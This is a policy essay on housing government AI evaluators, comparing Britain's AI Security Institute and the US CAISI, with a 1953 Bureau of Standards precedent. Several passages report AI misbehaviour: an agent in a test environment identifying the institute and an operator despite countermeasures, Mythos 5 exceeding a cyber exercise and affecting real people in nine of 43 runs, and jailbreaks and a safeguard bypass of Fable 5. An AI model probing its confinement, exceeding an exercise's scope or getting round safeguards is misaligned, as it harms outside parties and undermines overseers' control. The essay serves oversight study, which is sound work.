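By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, the technical report released with the product, credited the institute with finding seven universal jailbreaks. These are methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request of a given kind. Two months later OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Anthropic credited the British and American evaluators jointly with finding an attack serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards.

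The attacks also became harder to find. Computer Weekly reported, based on the institute's results, that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. The institute's work can't explain all of that improvement, since developers also employ their own attackers and hire outside ones.

These figures suggest why companies cooperate. Skilled attackers test their systems for free, some with knowledge of weapons that private testers are not allowed to have, and the companies learn about faults before customers or criminals do. A developer would have the same reasons to cooperate with an institute in the Cabinet Office or in an independent agency. Supporters of economic ministries need a case where a company gave evaluators access because the ministry looked after its commercial interests.

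DSIT's formal partnerships with AI companies covered both investment and work with the institute, but they did not start the institute's cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and OpenAI gave it access to o1 before that model's full release in December 2024. DSIT signed its first partnership in February 2025. The agreements may have deepened the existing cooperation.

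### Staff, pay and money

Hogarth reported in September 2023 that DSIT had employed one full-time frontier AI researcher that June. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff in London, and the number later passed 100.

The institute attracted researchers partly by adding a special allowance to ordinary civil service salaries, which would have been far too low to compete on their own. Research posts advertised in 2024 and 2025 paid between £65,000 and £145,000 in total. At the lower end, £35,720 was basic salary and £29,280 was a "technical talent allowance". At the upper end, the allowance was £76,230, more than half of the total. Senior researchers at the leading companies still earned far more, and those who joined the institute presumably did so partly because the work let them examine unreleased models from rival developers.

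DSIT's familiarity with business may have made such hiring easier. But the allowance looks more important, and a department with no responsibility for growth could pay one too. The evidence therefore supports flexible pay much more clearly than it supports housing the institute in any particular department.

The institute kept its funding through a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and within weeks shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It kept the institute, whose budget was later £66 million a year. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced" institute of its kind, in a statement quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

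A cabinet minister with an economic brief could certainly argue for the institute in budget talks, and the "security" label probably made that easier after 2025. But Andy Burnham abolished DSIT soon after becoming prime minister, and the institute continued under the Cabinet Office. Burnham later credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute, and called it a "global asset" in the parliamentary session that Byrne transcribed. Such support from successive prime ministers explains the institute's survival at least as well as its place in a ministry does.

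### Growth deals and safety tests in one department

On 14 February 2025, DSIT replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, the clearest sign of mission conflict. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. DSIT promised in the headline of its news release to tackle security risks "to unleash growth", and announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same release.

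The release gave the institute a narrower remit as well as a new name. The institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse run jointly with the Home Office. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this focus excluded bias. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, worried that the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed the government turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. On that view, an economic ministry had pulled the institute towards the security services, which is not the danger critics of economic ministries usually describe.

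The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, partly addressed the concern in a letter to Parliament, writing that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them, and that the country must not ignore it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, still included tests of self-copying and automated AI research. These tests concern the loss of control over AI, which a remit limited to criminals and hostile states would have excluded. The minister therefore did narrow what the institute tested, as the theory of mission conflict predicts, but mostly by cutting work on bias.

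DSIT's partnership with Anthropic came from a unit responsible for building up Britain's AI industry. The two sides agreed to explore how Anthropic's models could improve public services, and to continue the company's work with the institute on capabilities and security risks. In July 2025 DSIT signed an agreement with OpenAI. The company would explore investing in British data centres and expanding its London office, and would share more technical information with the institute. The December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind covered an automated science laboratory in Britain and early access to scientific tools, as well as joint research on AI safety.

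These agreements are the clearest example of the conflict. The technology secretary wanted investment from three companies whose models the secretary's own staff were testing, and the same documents covered both subjects. The safety research may have been good, and a department that talks to a developer about data centres can also press it to share more with the testers. But a reader of a reassuring report from the institute had fair reason to wonder whether the department's wish for investment had influenced it.

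No minister or official is known to have altered any of the institute's findings, either in the DSIT years or since. Some of what it published was awkward for the companies. In the same month as the Google DeepMind agreement, the institute said it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. A government statement quoted by Computer Weekly presented the results as a way to "unlock its benefits for growth", so ministers framed the findings in economic terms but did not change them. The institute also published material that was embarrassing only to itself. In April 2026 it described how an AI agent confined to a test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite the institute's initial countermeasures.

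This should give outsiders some comfort, because an institute under heavy pressure would be unlikely to lead with the news that all safeguards fail. But pressure usually affects things that leave no trace, such as which model gets tested first or how long a draft waits for approval. The AI Security Institute openly says that it cannot publish its full methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. Its first published results, in May 2024, identified the five models by colour instead of name, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. The institute may need this discretion to get voluntary access to models, but outsiders could not distinguish it from discretion requested by a growth minister.

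The movement of people between government and industry raises a related doubt about capture. Matt Clifford helped set up the 2023 taskforce, advised a later prime minister on AI and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In 2026 Clifford took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford was never one of the institute's testers, but the case is a warning that people who advise the prime minister can also move to AI companies.

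### Why the institute moved

On 22 July 2026 the government published a fact sheet on Burnham's reorganisation of Whitehall, which broke up DSIT. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and apps, went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. (The institute's website still placed it in DSIT in late November, but the fact sheet is the better authority.)

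Ministers' stated reasons for the move give little sign that they had accepted the case against economic ministries. The Cabinet Office said that DSIT's functions would go where they could be "vital engines of growth", since technology and innovation were not separate sectors of the economy. It said AI work was being transferred because getting the civil service to use AI was urgent. It gave no reason specific to the institute and did not cite safety or independence. The institute seems to have moved because the rest of AI policy was moving.

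The Institute for Government, a think tank, opposed the break-up. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop argued that DSIT had been one of the few well-planned new departments, and that Burnham was dismantling it just after it had got through the difficulties of being set up. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Business and scientific groups had warmly welcomed DSIT's creation, and Dunlop warned that its end would create uncertainty for companies and research institutions that had benefited from its dedicated attention and funding.

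Dunlop's main point about AI was that DSIT could consider it together with other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's digital strategy. Three departments would now have to coordinate what one had handled. This is the information argument for combining missions, made by someone with no evident stake in the AI companies. It applies more strongly to policy on AI adoption than to testing, because an institute that tries to break models needs developers, secure computers and the intelligence services much more than the staff who run government websites.

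The economic mission moved to the Cabinet Office too. Narayan, who now attends cabinet, is a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. When Leung gave up the two posts, the Cabinet Office published a tribute in which Narayan praised Leung for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres. Leung had therefore helped both to test the companies' models and to attract the data centres that run them. Holding both posts also meant that the institute's technical head could talk to the prime minister whenever it mattered, which is the advantage that supporters of housing evaluators at the centre of government have in mind.

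### The American interruption

On 1 September 2026, less than six weeks after the transfer, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a major model with relaxed safeguards for cybersecurity and biology specialists, without giving it to the institute for testing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

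Politico reported on 24 September that the cause was a request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director that American agencies test new models first. According to Stan, a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and justified the request by saying "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

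On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, as summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between these two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the news of the reversal. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

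The institute lost some of its access soon after leaving DSIT, an economic ministry, but the move was not necessarily the cause. An earlier American restriction took effect while the institute was still in DSIT. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the US Commerce Department barred non-Americans from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted the ban less than three weeks later. On its face, the ban covered the institute's British staff. No exemption for them has been reported, despite DSIT's good relations with Anthropic, which included a signed partnership.

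Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, notes that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Astra went on general release two days after Mythos 5.1. The institute had the same parent department, staff and reputation in both cases, so none of these can explain why the two companies acted differently. American agencies may have already cleared Astra, or Anthropic, whose models had been under an export ban in June, may have been more anxious to please Washington.

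On 4 August the institute published a report on how Mythos 5 had behaved during the institute's own cyber tests. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Four weeks after the report, the institute did not get the next model. The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing it for an embarrassing report. Anthropic's launch announcement already linked wider access to coordination with the US government, the White House made the same request to OpenAI, and Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident in October. If the company had been retaliating, voluntary access would be worth much less than its supporters think.

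Very little in this history suggests that the institute's access to models came from its parent department. The companies first promised a prime minister that they would give access, were slow to provide it while DSIT was in charge, and continued to provide it because the tests were useful to them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A British minister's standing with those firms matters less if they need the US government's permission to give access.

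A British law requiring companies to let the institute test any model they sell in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had made it available only to organisations in the United States. To reach such a model, a law would have to cover companies with offices or other business in Britain, and a company given conflicting orders by two governments would probably obey its home government. The institute regained access through talks that included the US government. The centre of government may be the best place from which to conduct such talks, but nothing public shows that a technology secretary would have done worse.

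### Writing to the prime minister

At the end of November the institute's directors wrote directly to Burnham, which would have been more awkward from inside DSIT. Their letter, published on the institute's website, went well beyond reporting on individual models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, they described evidence that AI companies' use of AI was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. They also believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

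The directors did not have to send the letter through a technology secretary, who might have wanted to soften it, or at least add a paragraph about opportunities, while courting the same companies. Alongside the letter, Burnham offered MPs four principles for an international agreement. One was independent verification, perhaps by experts working inside the AI companies, which would give testers access that no British evaluator can now demand.

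The episode is good evidence that an evaluator at the centre can get the government's attention, but only weak evidence that it can give unwelcome advice. Burnham had announced in September that AI would top Britain's agenda for its coming presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and the letter helped to make the case. Burnham had also heard similar worries from the leading laboratories, including Anthropic. A harder test would be a letter advising against the release of a model from a company about to build a data centre in Burnham's political heartland. Nobody outside government knows whether the institute has ever had reason to write such a letter.

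Parliament has found the institute hard to reach. In July 2026 the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The institute did not confirm the request until September, when it proposed a date on which MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay began in the month of the reorganisation and may have been only the disruption that Dunlop predicted. But a body that writes mainly for the prime minister has less need to answer anybody else, and no law obliges the institute to give MPs the findings it gives Downing Street.

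## The US center inside the Commerce Department

The US center is a better test than the UK institute of whether an economic ministry can protect an evaluator politically. The UK institute had a prime minister's support from the start, while the US center passed from a president who wanted it to one who had promised to repeal the order behind it. The center survived and still tests models before their release, but in 2026 it lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. The Commerce Department either failed to prevent these losses or took part in them.

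### Why NIST

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST several tasks, including writing guidelines for testing advanced models. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would do much of this work inside NIST.

NIST was an obvious choice. It had done measurement work for American industry since 1901, and in early 2023 it had published a voluntary framework for companies to manage AI risks. It had also tested face recognition software for two decades. Developers submit their algorithms to those tests voluntarily, and NIST publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Few other government bodies had a working program of voluntary testing with public results.

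Politicians of both parties regarded NIST as a technical body, and it had no power to fine companies. Creating a new agency would have required an act of Congress, and Congress was passing almost no AI legislation. The Commerce Department could open a unit in an existing laboratory under the president's order alone, and did so within days, but the next president could cancel the order just as quickly.

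### Agreements with developers

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) lists the agreements among the early work of Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director. The institute and its British counterpart then tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results, naming the models, before the end of the year.

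The center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow work in classified facilities.

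The center also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, Donald Trump's July 2025 national strategy. NIST did not say which terms had changed. Even without interfering with test results, a commerce secretary can influence the contracts that determine what testers get to see.

The center kept its access under two presidents with very different views on AI, and then widened it. This is a point in favour of the Commerce Department, although the companies had the same practical reasons to cooperate as in Britain. They also had reason to cooperate with the US government because it is their home government and controls their exports.

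### Surviving a change of president

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Kelly left about two weeks later. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the institute was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it continued testing models.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the center and described it as "pro-innovation". Officials said the change reflected a move towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to put the center into law, thought it had kept "many of the same functions" under both administrations. The center still wrote guidelines and tested models under voluntary agreements.

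Lutnick's additions were mostly about competition between countries. According to NIST, the center's tasks include assessing rival countries' systems, tracking the state of international competition and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A few months after the renaming, the center evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Lutnick called this a groundbreaking evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

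A foreign reader had good reason to discount the findings, because they were what the department wanted to hear and its secretary presented them as a national victory, though they may well have been right. Later assessments of Chinese models were more mixed and therefore easier to believe. In July 2026 the center rated GLM-5.2 as roughly equal to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and judged it potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese models it had tested.

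The argument about political protection holds up to this point. The center had allies who defended it as an asset to American industry. Obernolte called its evaluations essential for the regulators of particular industries and said it was unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency. In June 2026, OpenAI called for strengthening the center. The center's small size may also have helped, since abolishing it would have saved almost no money.

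### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Burns lost the job after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the White House had Burns removed after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The Trump administration had earlier designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

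The Commerce Department described the episode more mildly. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked Chris Fall instead. The accounts could both be true, because the department could have chosen Fall under pressure from the White House.

A government could reasonably bar people from testing a former employer's models for a year or two, but if the Post is right, the objection was to this particular employer. The UK institute has recruited senior people from the leading laboratories without this problem. An American researcher considering the same move now has to guess which companies the White House will object to next year.

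Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST less than three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. On 8 November, 16 weeks later, the center still had no permanent director.

### The missing page and the publication halt

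The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within a week of posting it. Visitors to the page on 11 May found an error message and were later redirected to the center's website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department gave no explanation. In early December, NIST's list of the center's news still did not include the agreements. Testing evidently continued, so the deletion mainly affected outsiders trying to find out which companies had promised what.

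The halt in June did more damage. Administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The center could still test models and share results inside the government.

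The instruction came as officials grew more worried about people using advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to keep attack methods secret, but it doesn't explain why the center could not publish a list of the models it had tested, with a line on each result.

In a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume, arguing that open findings help American developers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. These arguments about competitiveness are the kind of defence that supporters of housing evaluators in an economic ministry hope for. Budd sent the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, but not to the commerce secretary.

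### What has come out since June

The Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November went too far in saying that the center had stopped publishing its research. The first new assessment appeared on 17 July, a little over five weeks after news of the halt, and more followed.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | Chinese model |
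| After 14 August | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| Autumn | Practices for handling incidents during training and testing | Guidance |
| 24 November | Draft practices for measuring how much AI helps its users | Guidance |

The assessments are detailed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. In the joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the evaluators had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

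NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5 on average in the same exercise. It gives only this group average and does not name the models. Readers can tell that the American models were better attackers, but not which company's model was the most dangerous or how well its safeguards worked.

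None of the assessments since June is devoted to an American model. The most recent such assessment on NIST's list is a joint test with Britain from late 2024. The halt therefore reinforced a gap that was already about 18 months long, so the lack of a bad report on an American model is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

The reports on Chinese models also cover less than they used to. Trump's AI Action Plan told the center to study whether these models repeat Communist Party positions and censor answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. The DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship. In an August letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats 2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, complained that such findings no longer appeared. Nobody has said publicly who dropped them. The omission would be odd if the department's aim were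 to make Chinese models look bad.

Some results on frontier models have reached the public through a company instead. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry test developed with the center under a February 2025 research agreement. The government chose the subject. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale's research lead was most surprised that models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. These results are useful, but Scale sells testing services to companies as well as governments and can decide what to release.

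### The Mythos and Fable decision

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against cyberattacks. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Three days later Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all exports of Fable and Mythos and to withhold them from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. Anthropic suspended both models.

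In the letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The administration gave a fuller account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the full hacking ability of the more advanced model.

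Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has no direct responsibility for AI testing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, among the main figures in the affair, and describes a feud between Bessent and Cairncross over how to respond. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties were still asking for the reasons for the decision, Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post.

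The center had a peripheral role in these events. It seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, but its evaluations had little apparent effect on the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the order. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on reopening access, and Anthropic restored Fable to its customers on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts. The center was also peripheral when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

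This alone does not show that the center's work was ignored. Senior politicians normally make such decisions, and an evaluator has done its job if they have its evidence when they decide. But nobody outside the government can tell whether they had it. The center may have missed the workaround, in which case it needed more people or more time. It may have found the workaround and thought the risk tolerable, or reported it to officials who took no notice until Amazon complained. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and a short published assessment would have shown which one occurred.

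The affair also weakens the idea that companies have little to fear from an economic ministry. NIST cannot punish a developer, but it shares the Commerce Department with the bureau that controls exports. Anthropic's case suggests that a company can cooperate with one part of the department on testing and have another part shut down its business abroad within the week. There is no evidence that the center's test results led to the ban, and developers have kept cooperating. After June, however, fear of the department may explain their cooperation just as well as trust.

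### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

A week before Fable's release, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which officials gave as the reason for the publication halt. It requires three officials from outside the Commerce Department to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models: the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

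Models above a secret threshold become "covered frontier models", and their developers are asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to selected outside partners. The NSA's director helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch errors. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

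People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. The two could divide the work by classification. Under NIST's task list, the center leads unclassified evaluations, which would leave the classified measurement of hacking ability to the NSA and its partners. But unclassified results are the easiest to publish, so this division makes the June halt harder to justify.

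The White House completed a more detailed framework for the order's voluntary testing scheme in August. CBS News reported that it had not released the text by 10 September. Transformer relayed a report that the center's role in the framework would be "crucial", and Reuters later wrote, in October, that the center "plays a role". Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the center runs the tests, advises the agencies that do, or only handles contacts with companies.

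### Closer to the White House

The center's latest name has little to do with its work. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the center became CAISSI soon afterwards. Five days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice-president and Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

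The plan to have three of the center's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross became public on 12 October. According to a Reuters report citing the news site The Information, a White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting line to a White House office. Both accounts come from anonymous sources.

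The Mythos affair supports the hope that the change will give the center more prominence, because most of the officials who settled the matter had direct access to the president. An evaluator who works alongside them might at least be present when they make decisions. Supporters also hope for more money, but the allocation ABC News reported in November had not grown.

Critics fear political interference, and the two supervisors' records give them some grounds. Cairncross helped order the publication halt, and his office later asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. Kratsios, the science adviser, told Congress early in 2026 that the center should concentrate on what NIST does well, meaning standards. That view is respectable, but it gives people who test frontier models no reason to expect more influence.

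The change may be smaller than either side thinks. In April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the center, and by June Cairncross could stop its reports, so the October plan would formalize influence that already existed. NIST has also continued to issue the center's technical guidance. Its 24 November draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, which is how NIST has long handled such documents.

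### Budget

Estimates of the gap between the American and British budgets differ because they count different funding. The Associated Press put the center's budget at one-eighth of the British one, counting only its annual allocation of $10 million. Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British figure at almost six times as much. The extra $5 million is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology modernisation fund, spread over two years.

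The UK institute's £66 million is roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is nearly six times what the US center can spend in 2026 with the loan included, and nearly nine times its allocation alone. The second ratio is a better guide to the center's position once the loan runs out.

The type of department can't be the main explanation for the American center's small budget, although the theory of mission conflict would predict a small budget in an economic ministry. The British institute was also in an economic ministry when it received its much larger sum. Prime ministers wanted the British institute, while the American center depended on an allocation from Congress.

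Transformer found that the technical reports accompanying GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with finding none. The center may have found faults that the companies did not mention, and Anthropic had credited both evaluators for earlier work. The UK institute also has more than three times the center's staff.

### Which losses came from the Commerce Department

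Most of what went wrong in 2026 began above the department or outside it.

| Problem | Who was responsible | Would a different parent department have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of Burns | The White House, according to the Washington Post | Probably not |
| Deletion of the agreements page | The Commerce Department | Unclear, since it gave no reason |
| Halt to model assessments | Administration officials, including Cairncross | Probably not |
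| Classified testing assigned elsewhere | The president | Perhaps, if the parent were a security agency |
| Duty to oppose foreign regulation | The commerce secretary | Probably |
| Testing and export controls under one secretary | The department's existing structure | Yes |

The director's removal and the halt in publication could have happened at any unit whose head the president can dismiss at will. Moving the center to the energy or defence department, as some members of Congress have discussed, would leave both risks in place. A law protecting the director and the center's right to publish would address them more directly, wherever the center was housed.

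Housing the center in the Commerce Department does create some less dramatic problems. The center must test AI systems and also defend American companies against foreign rules. These duties conflict, and foreign governments will read its reports with that in mind. The department also handles export controls, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they reveal in voluntary testing. Lutnick could remove the duty to defend companies without moving the center, but separating the testers from export controls would require a move or a firm legal barrier.

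There is little evidence that the department buried findings to please the AI industry, which has been critics' main worry. The officials who stopped the reports cited national security, and one of the largest companies wanted the center strengthened. The department also forced a leading American developer to withdraw its best models. Still, American companies did benefit from the lack of published findings about their products, and a wish to spare them may have been part of the reason for it.

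The Commerce Department kept the center open but did little to defend its independence once the White House took an interest. Lutnick shared control of the center with two White House officials and, as far as outsiders know, did not resist the halt. Nobody has reported that he punished the center for a particular finding, the way an earlier commerce secretary punished the head of NIST's predecessor in 1953.

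## A commerce secretary against a government laboratory in 1953

In March 1953 Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's commerce secretary, forced out Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after the bureau's tests found a battery additive worthless. Few cases come closer to what critics of economic ministries fear, since the minister responsible for business punished a laboratory in his own department over a result that hurt a company. Astin kept his job in the end, and the finding stood. But most of what saved them came from outside the department, and some of it depended on the product being a powder that anyone could buy.

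### A measurement laboratory that tested products

Congress created the Bureau in 1901 as part of the Treasury. Two years later it moved to the new Department of Commerce and Labor, and stayed with Commerce when that department split in 1913. Its main job was to keep the national standards of length, mass and electrical resistance that industry checked its instruments against. By 1953 defence research made up 85% of its work. Testing goods, mostly cement for government buyers, made up about 1%. Tests for the agencies that dealt with false advertising and mail fraud cost less than $25,000 a year, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953).

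The Bureau tried to stay out of commercial quarrels. It normally tested branded goods only when another government agency asked, and it published findings about whole classes of product without naming brands. A manufacturer could therefore answer an unfavorable finding by saying that the Bureau had never tested his product and that his was different.

A commerce secretary had overruled a Bureau director once before. In December 1945 Edward Condon, Astin's predecessor, wrote to two magazines that had praised a waterproofing paint called Aquella, and the Bureau sent copies of the letter to more than 20,000 people who asked about the paint. Georgia's governor took up the matter on behalf of people who wanted to distribute it. Henry Wallace, then commerce secretary, withdrew the letter and told the manufacturer that the Bureau stood by its first report, which had rated the paint higher than later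 tests did. *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, treats the episode as a minor embarrassment.

### The powder and the blind test

By 1948 Jess Ritchie, a former bulldozer operator in Oakland, California, was selling AD-X2, a powdered battery additive made almost entirely of Epsom salt (magnesium sulfate) and Glauber's salt (sodium sulfate). When a lead-acid battery stands discharged for a long time, lead sulfate on its plates grows into hard crystals that resist charging. Ritchie claimed that the powder could restore such batteries. The Bureau of Standards had tested additives since 1919 without finding one that helped, and had published its view in a leaflet, *Battery Compounds and Solutions* (1931).

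Ritchie had many satisfied customers. The powder's instructions told them to clean the terminals, top up the liquid and charge the battery slowly, which can revive a weak battery even without the powder. Customers who treated every battery had no untreated ones for comparison.

In 1950 the Bureau let the National Better Business Bureau, a business-funded group that campaigned against false advertising, announce that AD-X2 had shown no benefit in its tests. The group distributed 50,000 copies of the announcement. The Bureau published a fuller report on additives, Circular 504, in January 1951, and Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 that year. Ritchie asked distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators then wrote to the Bureau.

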